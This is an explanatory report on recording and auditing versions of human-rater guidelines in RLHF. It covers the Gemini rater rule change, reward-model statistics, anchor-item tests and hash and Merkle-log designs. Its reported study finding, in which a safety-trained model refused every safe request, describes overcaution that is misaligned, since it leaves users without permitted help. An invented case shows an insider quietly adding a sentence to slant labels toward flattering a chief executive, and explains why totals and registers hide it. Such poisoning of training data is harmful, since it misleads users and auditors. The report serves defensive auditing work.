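### Google and GlobalLogic

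In December 2024 TechCrunch reported a rule change for contractors who rated answers from Gemini, Google's AI model. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, and had been allowed to skip prompts far outside their expertise. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche question about cardiology. Under the new rule, raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms.

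According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, one contractor objected that prompts would no longer go to people who knew more about them, which could make the ratings less accurate. The rule has some merit, since a layperson can still judge whether an answer about cardiology is readable and well organized, but their preference might then reflect only layout and tone. If the database stores the rating without the note, the only way to tell the two kinds of rating apart later is by the date the rule took effect.

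Press reports differ even on the old rule's wording. Android Authority quotes it as applying to raters without "critical expertise", while Techzine has "crucial expertise". The difference probably doesn't matter here, but it could if the disputed word were "may" or "must".

Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini’s AI answers*, a repost of Engadget's story, quotes Google's reply that its raters "perform a wide range of tasks across many different Google products and platforms". Google also said that the ratings do not directly impact its systems. The word "directly" means this could be true of several uses. The ratings might train a reward model, which would affect the main model only indirectly. They might help managers choose between candidate models without ever entering a training set, or they might only go into a quality report. A register entry that gave the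 purpose of each affected batch would leave much less room for interpretation.

A revision can also change what raters reward while the company truthfully says that its policy stands. Suppose a guideline told raters to mark down any answer containing a racial slur, and a revision lets the model repeat a slur that the user typed first. The company can still say that it does not allow its model to generate hate speech, if by "generate" it means producing the slur unprompted. But raters would now accept answers that they rejected the week before. An auditor would see this change in the stored difference between the two texts, but might not learn of it from the company's statement.

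### When versions mix in one dataset

Developers often want to train on comparisons from both before and after a revision. They can keep all the comparisons as they are, drop the older ones, pay raters to judge the old pairs again, or keep them all and account for the instruction version in the reward model. The right choice depends on how many prompts the revision affects and how much it changes which answers raters prefer.

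Keeping the labels from both versions is reasonable if the revision fixed a typo or concerned prompts that rarely occur in the data. If it changed which responses raters should prefer, the reward model learns a mixture that matches neither version, as in the earlier example of a new line about humility. A developer that never recorded its versions will keep all the labels by default, without knowing which version each one came from.

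Dropping the old comparisons leaves a dataset labeled under one consistent rule, but it can waste a lot of sound data. Suppose a revision affects only medical prompts, which account for 3,000 of 60,000 older comparisons. Discarding all 60,000 would throw away 57,000 that the revision did not affect. Removing only the 3,000 keeps the rest, but the developer has to identify them, and a topic filter will miss some. The model will also train on fewer medical comparisons unless the developer collects more.

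Relabeling keeps the old prompts and answers and asks raters to choose again under the new text. The work grows in proportion to the number of affected pairs, so relabeling suits narrow revisions. Raters often disagree even when the instructions stay the same, so the results need careful reading. At the 73% agreement rate of InstructGPT's raters, about 135 choices would flip if different raters judged 500 old pairs again under identical instructions. A developer that sees 135 flips after a revision has no evidence that the revision did anything. The developer should keep the original choices alongside the new ones. Since the answers may come from an older model, relabeled pairs can also train the reward model on mistakes that the current model no longer makes.

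Accounting for the version in the reward model takes a small addition to the Bradley-Terry formula. For a revision about hedging, it could look like this:

P(A preferred to B under version v) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + d_v × (h(A) − h(B)))

Here h is 1 for an answer that hedges and 0 for one that doesn't, and d_v is the extra weight that version v gives to hedging. If both answers hedge, or neither does, the added term is zero and the version makes no difference. If only A hedges, its lead grows by d_v. The developer sets d to zero for the oldest version and estimates it for the others. In the humility example, d would be about 1.1 for the revised version. When training the main model, the developer adds the weight from the version it wants the model to follow.

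To adjust for the version of the instructions, a developer has to model how it interacts with some feature of the answers. A fixed number of points for each version would cancel out, because raters judge both answers in a comparison under the same version. A developer that doesn't know which feature to use can give the reward model the version number along with the prompt and answer, and let it learn the differences. That requires many comparisons under every version, and a version used for five days may not have enough. Neither approach can separate the effect of the wording from the effects of other changes made at the same time, such as a vendor hiring new raters.

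All of these methods except keeping everything depend on correct version labels. For each training run, the register should state which method the developer used and how many comparisons it dropped or relabeled.

### An invented example of a quiet edit

An imaginary developer has two vendors, North and South. They made 80,000 comparisons under version 4.0 of the guideline. Raters agreed on only 58% of the medical ones, so the guideline editor drafted a rule that answers should name a source for medical claims. The head of data policy approved the change as version 4.1 on March 2. North began using the new version on March 9, and South, which had to translate it, began on March 11. Over the following weeks they made a batch of 100,000 comparisons, of which 500 concerned the developer's chief executive.

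On March 6, before any rater had opened version 4.1, someone added a sentence to the shared file from which both vendors took their copies. It told raters that if two answers about the chief executive were equally accurate, they should prefer the one that praised her leadership. The file still said "4.1" on its cover, and the person made no entry in the register, which therefore looked like this:

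| Version | Change | Reason | Author | Approver | In effect | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | New section on medical prompts | Raters' questions | Guideline editor | Head of data policy | North and South, January 12 | 80,000 |
| 4.1 | Medical claims need a named source | 58% agreement on medical prompts | Guideline editor | Head of data policy | North, March 9; South, March 11 | 100,000 |

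Nothing in this table would make an auditor suspicious. The reason for version 4.1 is genuine, two people signed it, and the counts add up to the size of the dataset. The only false statement is that the approved text of version 4.1 governed the 100,000 comparisons. In fact no rater ever worked from it. If the person had registered the edit, the table would have had a third entry:

| Version | Change | Reason | Author | Approver | In effect | Comparisons |
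|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | New section on medical prompts | Raters' questions | Guideline editor | Head of data policy | North and South, January 12 | 80,000 |
| 4.1 | Medical claims need a named source | 58% agreement on medical prompts | Guideline editor | Head of data policy | Never | 0 |
| 4.2 | Prefer praise of the chief executive if answers are equally accurate | "Fair treatment of company leaders" | Named employee | Named manager | North, March 9; South, March 11 | 100,000 |

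If the sentence were registered, an auditor reading the second table would see at once that it slants the data and would know whom to ask about it. The sentence would still be unacceptable, even though a manager might well have approved it.

Nobody can detect the edit from the register alone, because its stored copy of version 4.1 is the clean one. Someone has to compare that copy with the file the raters opened. The damage is also easy to overlook in the data, because even if the sentence had reversed the choice in all 500 comparisons, that would be only half a percent of the 100,000 in the batch.

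Suppose a rater at North mentions the sentence to an auditor in June. If the shared file kept its editing history, the developer can date the addition to March 6 and easily drop or relabel the 500 comparisons. Without that history, nobody can tell whether the sentence was already there under version 4.0. The developer would then have to treat as suspect every comparison about the chief executive made since the last date for which someone has a copy of the text raters actually used.

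## Deciding which revisions are material

TransPerfect's co-chief executive counted more than 70 updates in a year, and an auditor can't investigate every one. A revision is material if it changes which answer raters choose on some class of prompts. An auditor can guess whether it does by comparing the old and new text, but can only be sure by trying both on raters.

### Editorial, clarifying and substantive changes

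An editorial change fixes spelling, layout or a dead link, and should not affect raters' choices. A clarifying change spells out what a rule already meant, for example by adding that "medical claims" include claims about diet. A substantive change adds, removes or reorders a rule.

The person who makes an edit usually also labels it. An insider deliberately adding a slant would naturally call it a typo fix, but honest editors mislabel changes too. They know what they meant, so the old and new wording seem equivalent to them. Some edits look like formatting but change the instructions. For example, alphabetizing the ranked qualities in OpenAI's 2020 summary guideline to make them easier to find would have changed the priorities.

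Clarifications are the hardest revisions to label as material or not. Editors usually write them because some raters have misread a rule, and those raters should then choose differently. Suppose only half of a vendor's raters think the rule on naming a source for medical claims covers diet advice. On a pair of diet answers where only one names a source, those raters always pick that answer and the others split evenly, so it wins 75% of the time. Once the editor clarifies that the rule covers diet advice, that answer wins every time. The editor can truthfully say that the policy hasn't changed, even though choices on these pairs have shifted by 25 percentage points.

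### How small changes have moved labels and models

Replacing a worked example can be a material revision, because raters copy examples. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets of questions that paid workers wrote to test language models. For each dataset, they found the most common word pattern in the examples shown to workers, then counted how often it appeared in the workers' own questions. On average, about 73% of the examples and 61% of the collected questions shared the pattern. In a dataset about how long events last, every example used "how long", and so did 88% of the test questions, although workers could have asked for "the duration" instead.

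The examples and the questions might have matched only because both suited the task. To check, the researchers had graduate students write questions with and without examples. With examples, 68% of the questions about duration followed the dominant pattern, compared with 38% without. On a second task, the figures were 32% and 8%. Only ten people took part, so the sizes of these gaps are very uncertain.

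Parmar and colleagues also trained models only on questions that followed the pattern. The smaller models scored 55.9 on average on new questions with the pattern and 42.2 on questions without it, and the gap was narrower for larger models. All these models are tiny by today's standards, and the workers wrote questions rather than comparing answers. The result about models is now mainly of historical interest, but people probably still imitate the examples they see.

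In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) made an even smaller change, varying only the layout of the task and keeping the definitions and examples the same. They randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts, and each group labeled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. One layout put both questions on a single screen. Two put them on separate screens, in opposite orders. In the other two, people answered one question for all their tweets before starting the other.

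The share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the layouts, and the share marking offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%. Both shares were lowest when the two questions appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is also the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. An interface update that moved two questions onto one screen could therefore shift the share of each label by several percentage points, even if the guideline did not change.

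The researchers then trained a model called BERT on each group's labels. Balanced accuracy on offensive language, which averages the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so the layouts don't seem to have produced five distinct standards. BERT is an old model, so the study is better evidence about raters than about current systems.

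Kern and colleagues also cite survey research showing that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts. If this holds when raters compare responses, a new sentence about political tone is more likely to be material than one about checking arithmetic.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked whether raters' beliefs about a system's abilities affect their preferences. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly might prefer the cliff road, while one who doubts it would prefer the longer road. In their human study, simple priming about the system's abilities had a statistically significant effect on people's preferences.

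The effect may not carry over to chat answers, which differ from driving routes. But a guideline's introduction often describes the model, and an editor who added "this is our most capable model yet" would probably classify that as background. Some raters might then rate confident answers higher.

Leaving out an instruction can also have a large effect. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI safety project in which raters sampled four answers to each prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. The first model trained on this data refused every safe request in the evaluation set, although the safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data.

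The researchers traced the failure to a gap in their instructions. They had asked raters to collect diverse answers, but hadn't specified how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal among their four answers. Only a third did, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. Inexperience was probably not the cause, as these raters had worked on similar prompts for months. The researchers corrected the imbalance by replacing one imperfect answer to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50.

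The gap affected which answers the raters compared, not which they preferred. A revision that told raters to include a refusal in every set would have changed the model greatly without altering any choice between two given answers. A developer should therefore scrutinize any revision that changes which prompts or answers reach raters as closely as a material revision, even though the usual definition excludes it.

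The project also shows how vague instructions lead to labels that later become outdated. On prompts about self-harm, some raters favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. A model trained on those comparisons would still learn to give the US number after a rule about local hotlines was added, even if the rule looked like a clarification.

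Mu and colleagues also trained a model on outdated safety data, and it too refused many safe requests. Adding an automatic grader that applied specific current rules cut these refusals by 10%. The comparison involved whole datasets, so it can't show how much harm any single outdated rule did.

### Where raters have room to choose differently

A revision has the most influence where the other instructions don't already settle the choice. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often principles leave a choice unsettled. They took 21 general principles, such as rejecting cruelty or being helpful, and asked GPT-4o which answer each principle favoured in pairs from two public safety datasets. In 15–20% of pairs, principles favoured different answers. In the rest, either all the principles that applied agreed or no principle favoured either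 answer.

A revision that ranks one principle above another should mostly affect pairs of answers where the principles conflict. A new rule can also determine the choice when the existing rules give no reason to prefer either answer. For example, the invented sentence about praising the chief executive applied only when two answers were equally accurate.

Human raters also went against the principles in 28.9% of the cases where the principles agreed in Anthropic's dataset, and in 14.4% of such cases in a dataset from Peking University. The raters weren't working from the 21 principles, so these figures don't measure disobedience. Buyl and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4o's reading of a principle can be a matter of judgment.

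*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets many of these cases as raters misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that written principles can differ significantly from those enforced in practice. If so, some substantive revisions will be immaterial because raters never apply them. A developer would want to know this before announcing that its model follows a new rule.

### How a slant disappears in the totals

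An auditor can't rely on a batch's overall statistics to reveal a material revision. In the invented example, the quiet edit affected only the 500 comparisons about the chief executive, out of 100,000. Suppose one answer in every pair is more flattering than the other, and raters normally pick the flattering one half the time. If the edit raises this to 80% on those 500 pairs, the rate for the whole batch rises only from 50% to 50.15%.

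Raters then make 150 more flattering choices than they otherwise would, and the overall rate rises from 50% to 50.15%. The standard error, which measures how much such a rate varies by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100,000), or about 0.16 points. The shift is therefore about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about a third of the time. If the auditor compares the batch with the 80,000 comparisons made under the previous version, the standard error of the difference rises to about 0.24 points.

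The effect on the reward model is much easier to see. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap that matches a choice rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so the gap is zero at 50% and ln 4, or about 1.39, at 80%. The other 99,500 comparisons don't dilute this gap, provided the reward model learns to treat prompts about the chief executive separately.

Training the main model can then exaggerate the preference. Developers usually reward the model for high scores but penalize it for moving too far from a reference model. Buyl and colleagues write the weight on this penalty as λ. If training reaches the exact optimum, a reward gap multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the favoured kind of answer by e^(gap/λ). Suppose the reference model flatters the chief executive half the time. With λ at 1, the trained model flatters him or her 80% of the time, the same rate at which the raters favoured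 flattering answers. The rate rises to 94% with λ at 0.5 and to more than 99% with λ at 0.25.

Real training rarely reaches that optimum. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models reproduced human priorities fairly well, but the language models trained against them did not. They measured the distance between Llama-3 8B's ranking of the principles and the human raters' ranking, where 0% means the same order and 100% means a complete reversal. On Anthropic's dataset, the distance was 69% before training and 71% after. But in the OpenAI project, 1% of the data was enough to make a model refuse everything. The reward gap is therefore a good measure of what the comparisons teach, but it doesn't reliably predict how the finished model will behave.

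### Testing a revision on anchor items

A developer can test directly whether a revision is material by having raters judge the same anchor items under both wordings. It randomly divides the raters into two groups, gives one the old text and the other the new, and has both work at the same time in the same interface. Before the test, it decides which answer in each pair counts as, say, the flattering one, because shifts in opposite directions could otherwise cancel out.

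The number of items needed depends on how small a shift the developer wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the choice rates under the old and new wording, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a shift when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of the stated size if it exists. With an even split under the old wording, the formula gives these figures:

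| Choice rate under the new wording | Resulting reward gap | Items per version |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1,565 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 388 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 93 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 39 |

So about 390 items per version are enough to detect a ten-point shift, and 39 are enough to detect the slant in the invented example. Both groups can judge the same items. Reusing items removes some of the variation between the two sets, which the formula treats as separate, so its figures are usually slightly higher than necessary.

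The assumption that every judgment is independent is less realistic. If one rater judges 20 items, that rater's habits affect all 20 choices. Kern and colleagues accounted for this clustering in their statistical tests. With an assumed correlation of 0.05 between one rater's choices, the developer has to multiply the number of judgments by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The 388 judgments per version become about 757, which requires 38 raters judging 20 items each.

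The two groups have to work at the same time because even one rater's judgments vary between occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated in the public dataset PRISM. In about 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

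In a second dataset, raters scored how harmful various prompts were. For pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and zero to a reworded version. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A vendor that replaced some of its raters could therefore shift the labels considerably without changing the guideline.

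These were scores on a scale, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task. Still, a third group of raters working from an exact copy of the old text is a useful control. If the two groups with the old text differ from each other as much as the old-text and new-text groups do, the revision probably didn't cause the difference.

Experienced raters may keep applying the old rule out of habit, which would hide a real effect. Using only new recruits avoids this, but they may not behave like the people who do the actual work. A careful test would include both kinds of rater and report their results separately.

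### Choosing the items and reading the result

An anchor test can detect a shift only on topics that its items cover. A random draw of 390 comparisons from the invented batch would contain about two concerning the chief executive. For a declared revision, the developer can use the computed difference between the texts to choose the topics. It should favour pairs on which raters are fairly evenly split, since a new rule is unlikely to change a choice that everyone already makes.

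Quiet edits give the auditor no declared difference to work from, so the auditor should keep a standing set of items on subjects that an insider might want to slant, such as the developer's executives, investors, competitors and regulators. Ten such topics with 39 items each would take 390 items per version. But ten separate tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Lowering the level for each test to 0.5% reduces that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of items needed per topic from 39 to about 66.

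The group with the new wording must also work from the file that raters open, because the register's copy won't contain an undeclared edit. The auditor should keep the standing items secret, because an insider who knew their topics could slant the instructions on a different topic.

A test that finds no shift doesn't prove that a revision is immaterial. With 390 items per version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points either way. To show that a revision moves choices by less than five points, a developer would need about 1,700 items per version, even if the true effect were zero. The attestation should therefore state how large a shift the test could have missed.

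### Which revisions to test first

Testing 70 revisions a year, with 388 items judged under the old version and 388 under the new, would take about 54,000 judgments, more than half the size of the invented batch. A large developer could do this, but most of the effort would go to testing typo corrections.

It takes less work to have a second person read the computed difference without seeing the editor's label or reasons. This reviewer tries to write one comparison on which a careful rater would choose differently under the two texts. If the reviewer succeeds, the revision goes to an anchor test. Changes to worked examples, the order of a list, screen layout, time limits or the description of the model should be tested even if the reviewer fails, because their effects are hard to foresee by reading. For changes to what raters collect, such as the number of refusals in a set, the developer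 should instead count the prompts and answers before and after.

The auditor can also test a random sample of the revisions that the reviewer passed, but this offers limited protection. If one of 60 supposedly editorial revisions is slanted, a random sample of ten has only a one in six chance of including it, and even then the test might miss the shift.

Testing the current text against the text from a year ago covers all 60 revisions at once and catches a slant that someone introduced in small steps. If five revisions each move choices by two points in the same direction, detecting any one of them would take about 9,800 items per version, but detecting their combined ten-point shift takes only 388. The test can miss revisions that push in opposite directions, because their effects can cancel out even though each one slanted the comparisons made while it was in force.

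If the yearly test finds a shift, the developer can look for its source by testing a version from the middle of the year, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the shift, and so on. About six rounds are enough to search 60 revisions if one of them clearly caused the shift and the register holds the full text of every version. The developer then adds the result to that revision's entry, next to the editor's original label.

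## Attaching the guideline version to every comparison

A version register lists the comparisons that each version of the instructions governed. The developer can work out afterwards from dates which version applied to each comparison, or the labeling software can record the version as the rater makes the comparison. Recording it at the time is far more reliable, provided the software stores a hash of the files it showed the rater. A version number typed into a settings page is much weaker evidence.

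OpenAI's public release of the data behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* contains 64,832 comparisons. The sample record in its documentation has the Reddit post, two summaries with the source of each, the rater's notes, the choice, a code for the rater, the batch ("batch9") and a confidence rating. It has no field for the instructions, and no date from which a reader could work out which version applied.

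The gap matters because the researchers kept reusing old labels. They trained each reward model on all the comparisons they had collected so far, so the 10,790 comparisons behind the first model also went into the next one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that their quality procedures became more rigorous during the project. An auditor could not tell from the data whether raters had the same FAQ in batch 3 as in batch 10.

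### Three designs

A developer can put one version label on each batch. This takes almost no work and suits projects whose instructions differ by batch. In OpenAI's release, the name "cnndm1" marks ratings of news summaries, for which raters had extra instructions, such as giving less weight to how smoothly the sentences ran. But if the instructions change halfway through a batch, or reach one vendor before another, the label will be wrong for part of the batch.

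A version number on each record solves both problems. The software stamps "4.0" or "4.1" on every comparison when the rater submits it, so an analyst can separate the two versions even if a batch contains both. However, someone can still change the guidelines without changing the version number.

The software can compute a hash, or fingerprint, of the guideline files it serves to raters and store it with each choice they make. The developer also enters the hash of every approved version in a transparency log, a record it can add to but can't change or delete entries from without outsiders being able to notice. An auditor can then check whether the text that raters opened was an approved version.

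### The quiet edit under each design

In the invented example, raters at North and South opened a file with an extra sentence favouring praise of the chief executive. The file was still numbered 4.1, and the register still contained the text without that sentence.

| Design | What the auditor finds | Exposes the edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the batch | One label, "4.1", which matches the register | No |
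| Version number on each record | "4.1" on 100,000 records, which matches the register | No |
| Hash on each record, register in a transparency log | A hash that matches no approved version | Yes, if the software hashes the file raters open |

The software must compute the hash from the file it sends to the rater's screen, as the last row requires. If it instead looks up "4.1" in the register and copies the hash it finds there, all 100,000 records will carry the hash of a text that no rater saw.

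The software should also store a copy of every file it serves. Nobody can turn a hash back into text, so without the copy the auditor would know that raters had worked from unapproved guidelines but couldn't read them. With the copy, the auditor can run a diff against the approved file and see the added sentence.

South's raters read a translation, which has its own hash. South's translator worked from the altered file in good faith, so the translation contains the sentence too. If the developer registers only the translation's own hash, South's records will match the register despite the alteration. The entry for each translation should therefore include the hash of the file the translator worked from. In the example, that hash belongs to no approved version, so the developer would see the mismatch before South's raters start on March 11.

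North's raters start on March 9. If the labeling software checks each new file against the log before serving it, it can block the altered file that morning, before anyone uses it to make a comparison. The insider would then need to register the sentence, with a name attached, or tamper with the software.

The hashes alone would not be enough, because an insider with access to the developer's databases could cover up the edit in two ways. The insider could replace the register's clean copy of version 4.1 with the altered one, so that the records match it. The log prevents this because it already holds the hash of the clean text. The insider could also overwrite the hash on the 100,000 records. To prevent that, the developer has to commit the comparisons to the log too, for instance by entering one hash each evening that covers all of the day's records.

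### How the hash and the log work

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a second file with the same hash. An instruction set has many parts, so the software lists them in a manifest with the hash of each, then hashes the manifest. Changing one answer in the FAQ changes the FAQ's hash, and therefore the manifest's. The manifest's 32-byte hash, stored on each record, therefore identifies the version of every part that exists as a file.

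A hash hides a long text well but a short one badly. Suppose one part of the manifest contains only the time limit, "180 seconds". An outsider who obtained its hash could hash every whole number of seconds up to an hour and find the match almost immediately. The usual defence is a salt, a random string that the developer adds to the text before hashing:

hash = SHA-256(salt ‖ text), where ‖ means joining the two end to end

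The developer stores the salt with the text and shows the salt only to the auditor. Without it, an outsider can't test guesses about the text against the hash, and someone with a leaked guideline can't confirm that it is genuine. The developer can't later substitute a different text by changing the salt, because finding a salt that works would be as hard as finding two files with the same hash. But if the developer loses the salt, nobody can check the text against the hash again.

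The log needs a structure that lets outsiders check it without reading all of it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe one for website certificates, the files that let a browser confirm it has reached the right site. Their protocol is an experimental one from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. It uses a Merkle tree, in which the log hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, is left. Laurie and colleagues define the two steps like this:

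- leaf = Hash(00 ‖ entry)
- node = Hash(01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The prefixes 00 and 01 stop anyone from passing off a node from inside the tree as an entry. Laurie and colleagues work through a tree with seven entries. If the entries are seven versions of a guideline, the first six have the leaf hashes a to f and the seventh has the leaf hash j. The log combines them as follows, leaving out the prefixes:

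- g = Hash(a, b), h = Hash(c, d), i = Hash(e, f)
- k = Hash(g, h), l = Hash(i, j)
- root = Hash(k, l)

To prove that version 4 is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof made up of three hashes, c, g and l. The auditor hashes the entry for version 4 to get d, combines c and d into h, then g and h into k, and finally k and l into the root. If the result equals the log's published root, version 4 is in the tree. The proof also gives the auditor c, the hash of version 3, which is another reason to salt the entries.

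A consistency proof shows that nobody has rewritten the earlier entries. When the log held only four versions, its root was k. An auditor who recorded k then needs only one more hash, l, to check those entries now. If k and l combine into the current root, the first four entries are unchanged. If anyone had altered version 2 since then, the tree would contain a different value in place of k, and k and l would not combine into the current root.

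The date has to come from outside the developer, since a company can set its own clock to any date. In certificate transparency, the log operator returns a signed timestamp for each entry it accepts. A timestamp like this proves that the text existed by that time, but not when somebody wrote it or whether raters were already using it. The auditor therefore checks the timestamp against the time of the first comparison made under that hash. If the comparison came first, the developer used the text before registering it.

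Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log in their design can show different versions of itself to different visitors, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. The organization that issues certificates keeps its own log, and other parties check that it operates correctly, add their signatures and may keep copies. An AI developer could likewise keep its own log of guideline versions, with the auditor and perhaps the vendors signing each new root.

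To check a single comparison, an auditor would go through these steps:

1. Hash the record with its salt, and use an inclusion proof to confirm that it belongs to the root that the developer logged that evening. If it does, nobody has altered the record since.
2. Find the register entry with the same instruction hash as the record.
3. Get the texts and salts for that entry from the developer and compute the hash again.
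4. Confirm with an inclusion proof that the register entry is in the log, using a root obtained from someone other than the developer.
5. Compare the log's timestamp for the entry with the time the rater submitted the choice.

The quiet edit fails at step 2, since no register entry has the hash that North's records carry.

### A sample record and what it costs

A record from North on the second day of the invented batch might look like this:

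| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | N-048812 | Lets the register and the auditor refer to it |
| Prompt and answers | Three IDs, with the model behind each answer | Leads to the texts |
| Choice | B | The label that training uses |
| Original choice | B | Shows whether a reviewer changed it |
| Rater | r-2093 | A code, for which only the vendor has the name |
| Vendor and language | North, English | Separates originals from translations |
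| Submitted | March 10, 14:02 | Allows a check against the log's timestamp |
| Version label | 4.1 | Convenient for people |
| Instruction hash | 7be1…c40a | Computed from the files the software served |
| Instructions last opened | March 9, 09:15 | Shows whether the rater had seen this version |
| Use | Reward model training | Separates training data from evaluation data |
| Record salt | 16 random bytes | Stops outsiders from guessing the record from its hash |

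Each comparison carries both a version label and an instruction hash because an auditor learns the most when the two disagree. Here the label is 4.1, but the hash is not the one registered for that version.

Recording when the rater last opened the instructions shows whether they had opened the current version. A rater who read version 4.0 in February might make comparisons on March 10 without opening the new version the software has started serving. The simplest fix is for the software to withhold tasks after a revision until the rater has opened the new version.

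Recording the guideline version takes little storage. A 32-byte hash on each of a million comparisons adds 32 megabytes, or 64 if the developer stores it as text. The sample record in OpenAI's release is roughly 2,000 characters long, so a 32-byte hash would make it less than 2% bigger. Hashes for all 64,832 comparisons in that release would take up about 2 megabytes.

Inclusion proofs are small because each level of a Merkle tree halves the number of hashes. Twenty levels are enough for 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, so a proof for one of a million comparisons contains at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A proof for one comparison in OpenAI's release would need 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. An auditor who sampled 1,000 comparisons from a million would receive about 640 kilobytes of proofs.

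### What the hash leaves open

A matching hash shows which files the software served, but the rater may have clicked through them without reading. Few people would reread Apple's 170 pages after every update. The software can instead show just the changed passage and ask a question about it before the next task. That notice is also an instruction, possibly the only one the rater reads closely, so it belongs in the manifest.

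Software can record the guideline text more reliably for AI graders than for human ones. The program that asks a model to compare two answers also sends it the instructions, so a hash computed at that point covers exactly the instructions the model received, though the model may still apply them badly.

Raters may also read the text and not follow it, or follow it differently over time. The 2020 summarization researchers worried about "labeler drift," a gradual shift in the criteria raters apply as new people join and experienced ones do more of the task. To monitor it, they included comparisons between a summary from their baseline model and one written by a person in most batches. The share of raters who preferred each stayed constant within noise. A hash of the text can't detect drift, because raters can change how they apply the text while it stays the same. Anchor items like these comparisons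 can detect it, and so can testing the collected data against the declared rules.

The hash also doesn't cover instructions that raters get by chat or voice. In the 2020 project, raters discussed difficult comparisons in a shared chat room, so they could pick up rules from one another that no researcher had written. The developer can cover official rulings by including the clarification tracker in the manifest, so that each new ruling changes the hash on the next comparison. Phone calls can't be covered this way, so the auditor can only ask raters what people told them, and some won't remember or won't want to say.

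An insider who controls the labeling software could show raters the altered guideline and hash the clean one. The developer can make this harder by not letting the people who edit guidelines change the software. The auditor can also open a rater account without notice, save the text on the screen and compare it with the registered version. This works only if the insider can't recognise the auditor's account, so the vendor should set it up like any other.

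Finally, the register may have contained false entries from the start. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) set out SCITT, an IETF standard for registering signed statements about products such as software. They state explicitly that an issuer can register a false statement, and that registration proves only who produced it. If a manager approves the sentence about the chief executive and gives "fair treatment of company leaders" as the reason, every hash will match. No cryptographic method can fix this. The auditor has to read the text, and the log helps only by keeping the sentence, the date and the manager's name where nobody can remove them.

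An issuer can also register some statements and withhold others. Birkholz and colleagues advise users not to accept a statement that lacks a receipt, the log's signed proof that the statement is in it. A developer can apply the same rule by having its training software leave out any comparison whose instruction hash isn't in the log. Laurie and colleagues similarly wanted web browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that no log contained, which would force issuers to log every certificate. Their logs also let website owners look for certificates they never requested. In the same way, the log operator could notify the author and approver named in each new guideline entry, so that they would soon catch anyone who used their names without permission.

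### Objections

The usual complaint about cost is reasonable for engineering but not for storage. The labeling software has to serve the instructions itself, compute the hash and store each version. OpenAI was well placed to do this in 2020 because it had built its own labeling website and could easily move the data into a central database. A vendor that emails raters a PDF can't do this, because no software records which copy each rater has open.

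A simpler option for a small project is to have the software close the current batch whenever any instruction file changes and put one hash on each batch. No batch then contains two versions, so this works as well as a hash on every record. The software has to close the batch automatically because an insider who secretly edits the instructions won't close it by hand.

Adding a comma to the guidelines produces a completely different hash, and saving the file again without changing a word can too. A project with 60 clarifications will have about 60 hashes, some with only a few hundred comparisons. An analyst who treated each hash as a separate condition would learn very little.

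The analyst doesn't have to do that. Each hash leads to a register entry, which includes the results of any test of whether the revision was material, so the analyst can pool versions that raters treat alike. Hashing the plain text separately from the full file also helps. If only the file's hash has changed, the revision affected layout or images, not wording. Such changes can still matter, as the experiment with five screen layouts for labeling tweets showed, so the analyst should use the plain-text hash to sort revisions but never to ignore them.

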